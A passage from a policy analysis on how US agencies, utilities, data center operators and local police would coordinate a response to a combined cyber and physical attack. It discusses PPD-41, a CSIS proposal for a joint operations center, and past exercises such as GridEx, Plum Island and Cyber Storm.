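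On November 25 a White House spokeswoman mentioned the Force as part of an effort that included "protecting America's critical infrastructure" (Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026)). Her statement gave the Force no new power. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to work with the Force, but that group coordinates investigations and lawsuits over the misuse of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

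The Force could still matter in a crisis because of its chairman, Jay Clayton. He is also Director of National Intelligence, so his office would lead intelligence support under PPD-41. Since November he has also been acting national cyber director, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. He could quickly bring together the intelligence agencies and the White House cyber staff. But his influence would come from holding all three posts, and he is due to give up the cyber post when the Senate confirms a permanent director.

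### Proposals for a clearer chain of command

*How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes a stronger version of the coordination group. Visiting fellow Andrew Faulhaber argues in it that CISA "lacks clear authoritative powers" to direct other agencies in a crisis. He wants a lead organization, such as CISA, to have more authority and to work in a physical operations center beside the Energy Department, the FBI, the military, intelligence agencies, and state and local officials. He would build this on an expanded version of CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which already plans with companies.

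A shared room would let officials keep talking if the attack disrupted phones and email. It would also let an Energy Department official hear the FBI's concerns before telling a utility to reconnect a line. Faulhaber wants closer communication with the private sector but does not list utilities or data center companies among the center's members. Both should be members, since they would carry out most of the decisions.

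The center would also need ways to reach people outside Washington. Castellanos, writing in POWER, advises utilities to set up communication links that do not depend on commercial phone networks, so that they can reach neighboring utilities, grid operators and priority customers. A data center that its utility has not chosen as a priority customer might not get such a link.

Putting CISA in command would be harder than building the center. The Federal Power Act gives emergency powers to the Energy Secretary, and Congress would have to change the law to transfer them. A president could instead tell department heads to follow CISA's decisions on certain questions, such as the order in which hacked systems reconnect. CISA may not have enough staff even for that, and it knows less about electricity than the Energy Department. For an attack like this one, the president could reasonably put the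 Energy Department in charge of restoring power and name one White House official to settle disputes within hours.

Local police should help write the response plan before a combined attack happens. Police1 notes that a data center company may have large resources while the department that answers its emergency call has only a handful of officers. Mike Chapman, the sheriff of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has a large concentration of data centers, wants operators, police, firefighters, emergency managers and national security agencies to agree on common procedures. He would then test whether a dispatcher can reach the right person at 2 a.m. and whether responders can get into the building.

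His proposal would prevent several of the first-hour problems at little cost. The sheriff and the utility could agree in advance on how to photograph and release a damaged substation, and the fire chief could learn which generators supply which halls. CISA could help through its ten regional offices, since its October strategy calls for equipping advisers to help communities with cyber and physical risks, according to MeriTalk. Local planners cannot settle whether the base or the hospital gets fuel, but the sheriff could learn in advance whom to ask.

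### What exercises have tested

No public exercise appears to have combined a damaged substation, a hacked utility and a threatened AI data center. The Army's rehearsal at Fort Bragg came closest, but it focused on deploying troops, and no data center company is known to have taken part.

The electricity industry's GridEx exercises have tested the emergency powers more directly. After the 2019 exercise, NERC recommended that industry and government work out in advance how grid security emergency orders would be written and issued. Otherwise, a hastily drafted order might require a utility to operate its equipment unsafely.

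In 2018 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, and the Energy Department tested engineers on a small, isolated grid on Plum Island, New York. The engineers had to restart the grid and keep power flowing to a building that stood in for a critical national asset while a team of mock attackers interfered with the controls. New attacks undid some of their progress. Grid power might likewise fail again after it first returns to the data center, so the operator should not cancel fuel deliveries right away. The organizers had chosen in advance which building came first, so the engineers did not have to decide between it and other priorities, such as a hospital.

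CISA also runs Cyber Storm, a national exercise held every two years, which CSIS recommends as a way to work with industry to find weaknesses. The 2024 exercise included an attack on cloud services and gave food and agriculture companies a prominent part. It tested how companies and agencies share information during a cyberattack, but not how they divide scarce fuel after a physical attack.

PPD-41 requires a review after a coordination group dissolves, with a report to the Cyber Response Group within 30 days. Agencies must then correct their plans where needed. The directive does not give the utility, the data center or the sheriff a right to see the report. For local exercises, Chapman suggests assigning each gap to a named person and setting a deadline for fixing it, which would be useful here too.
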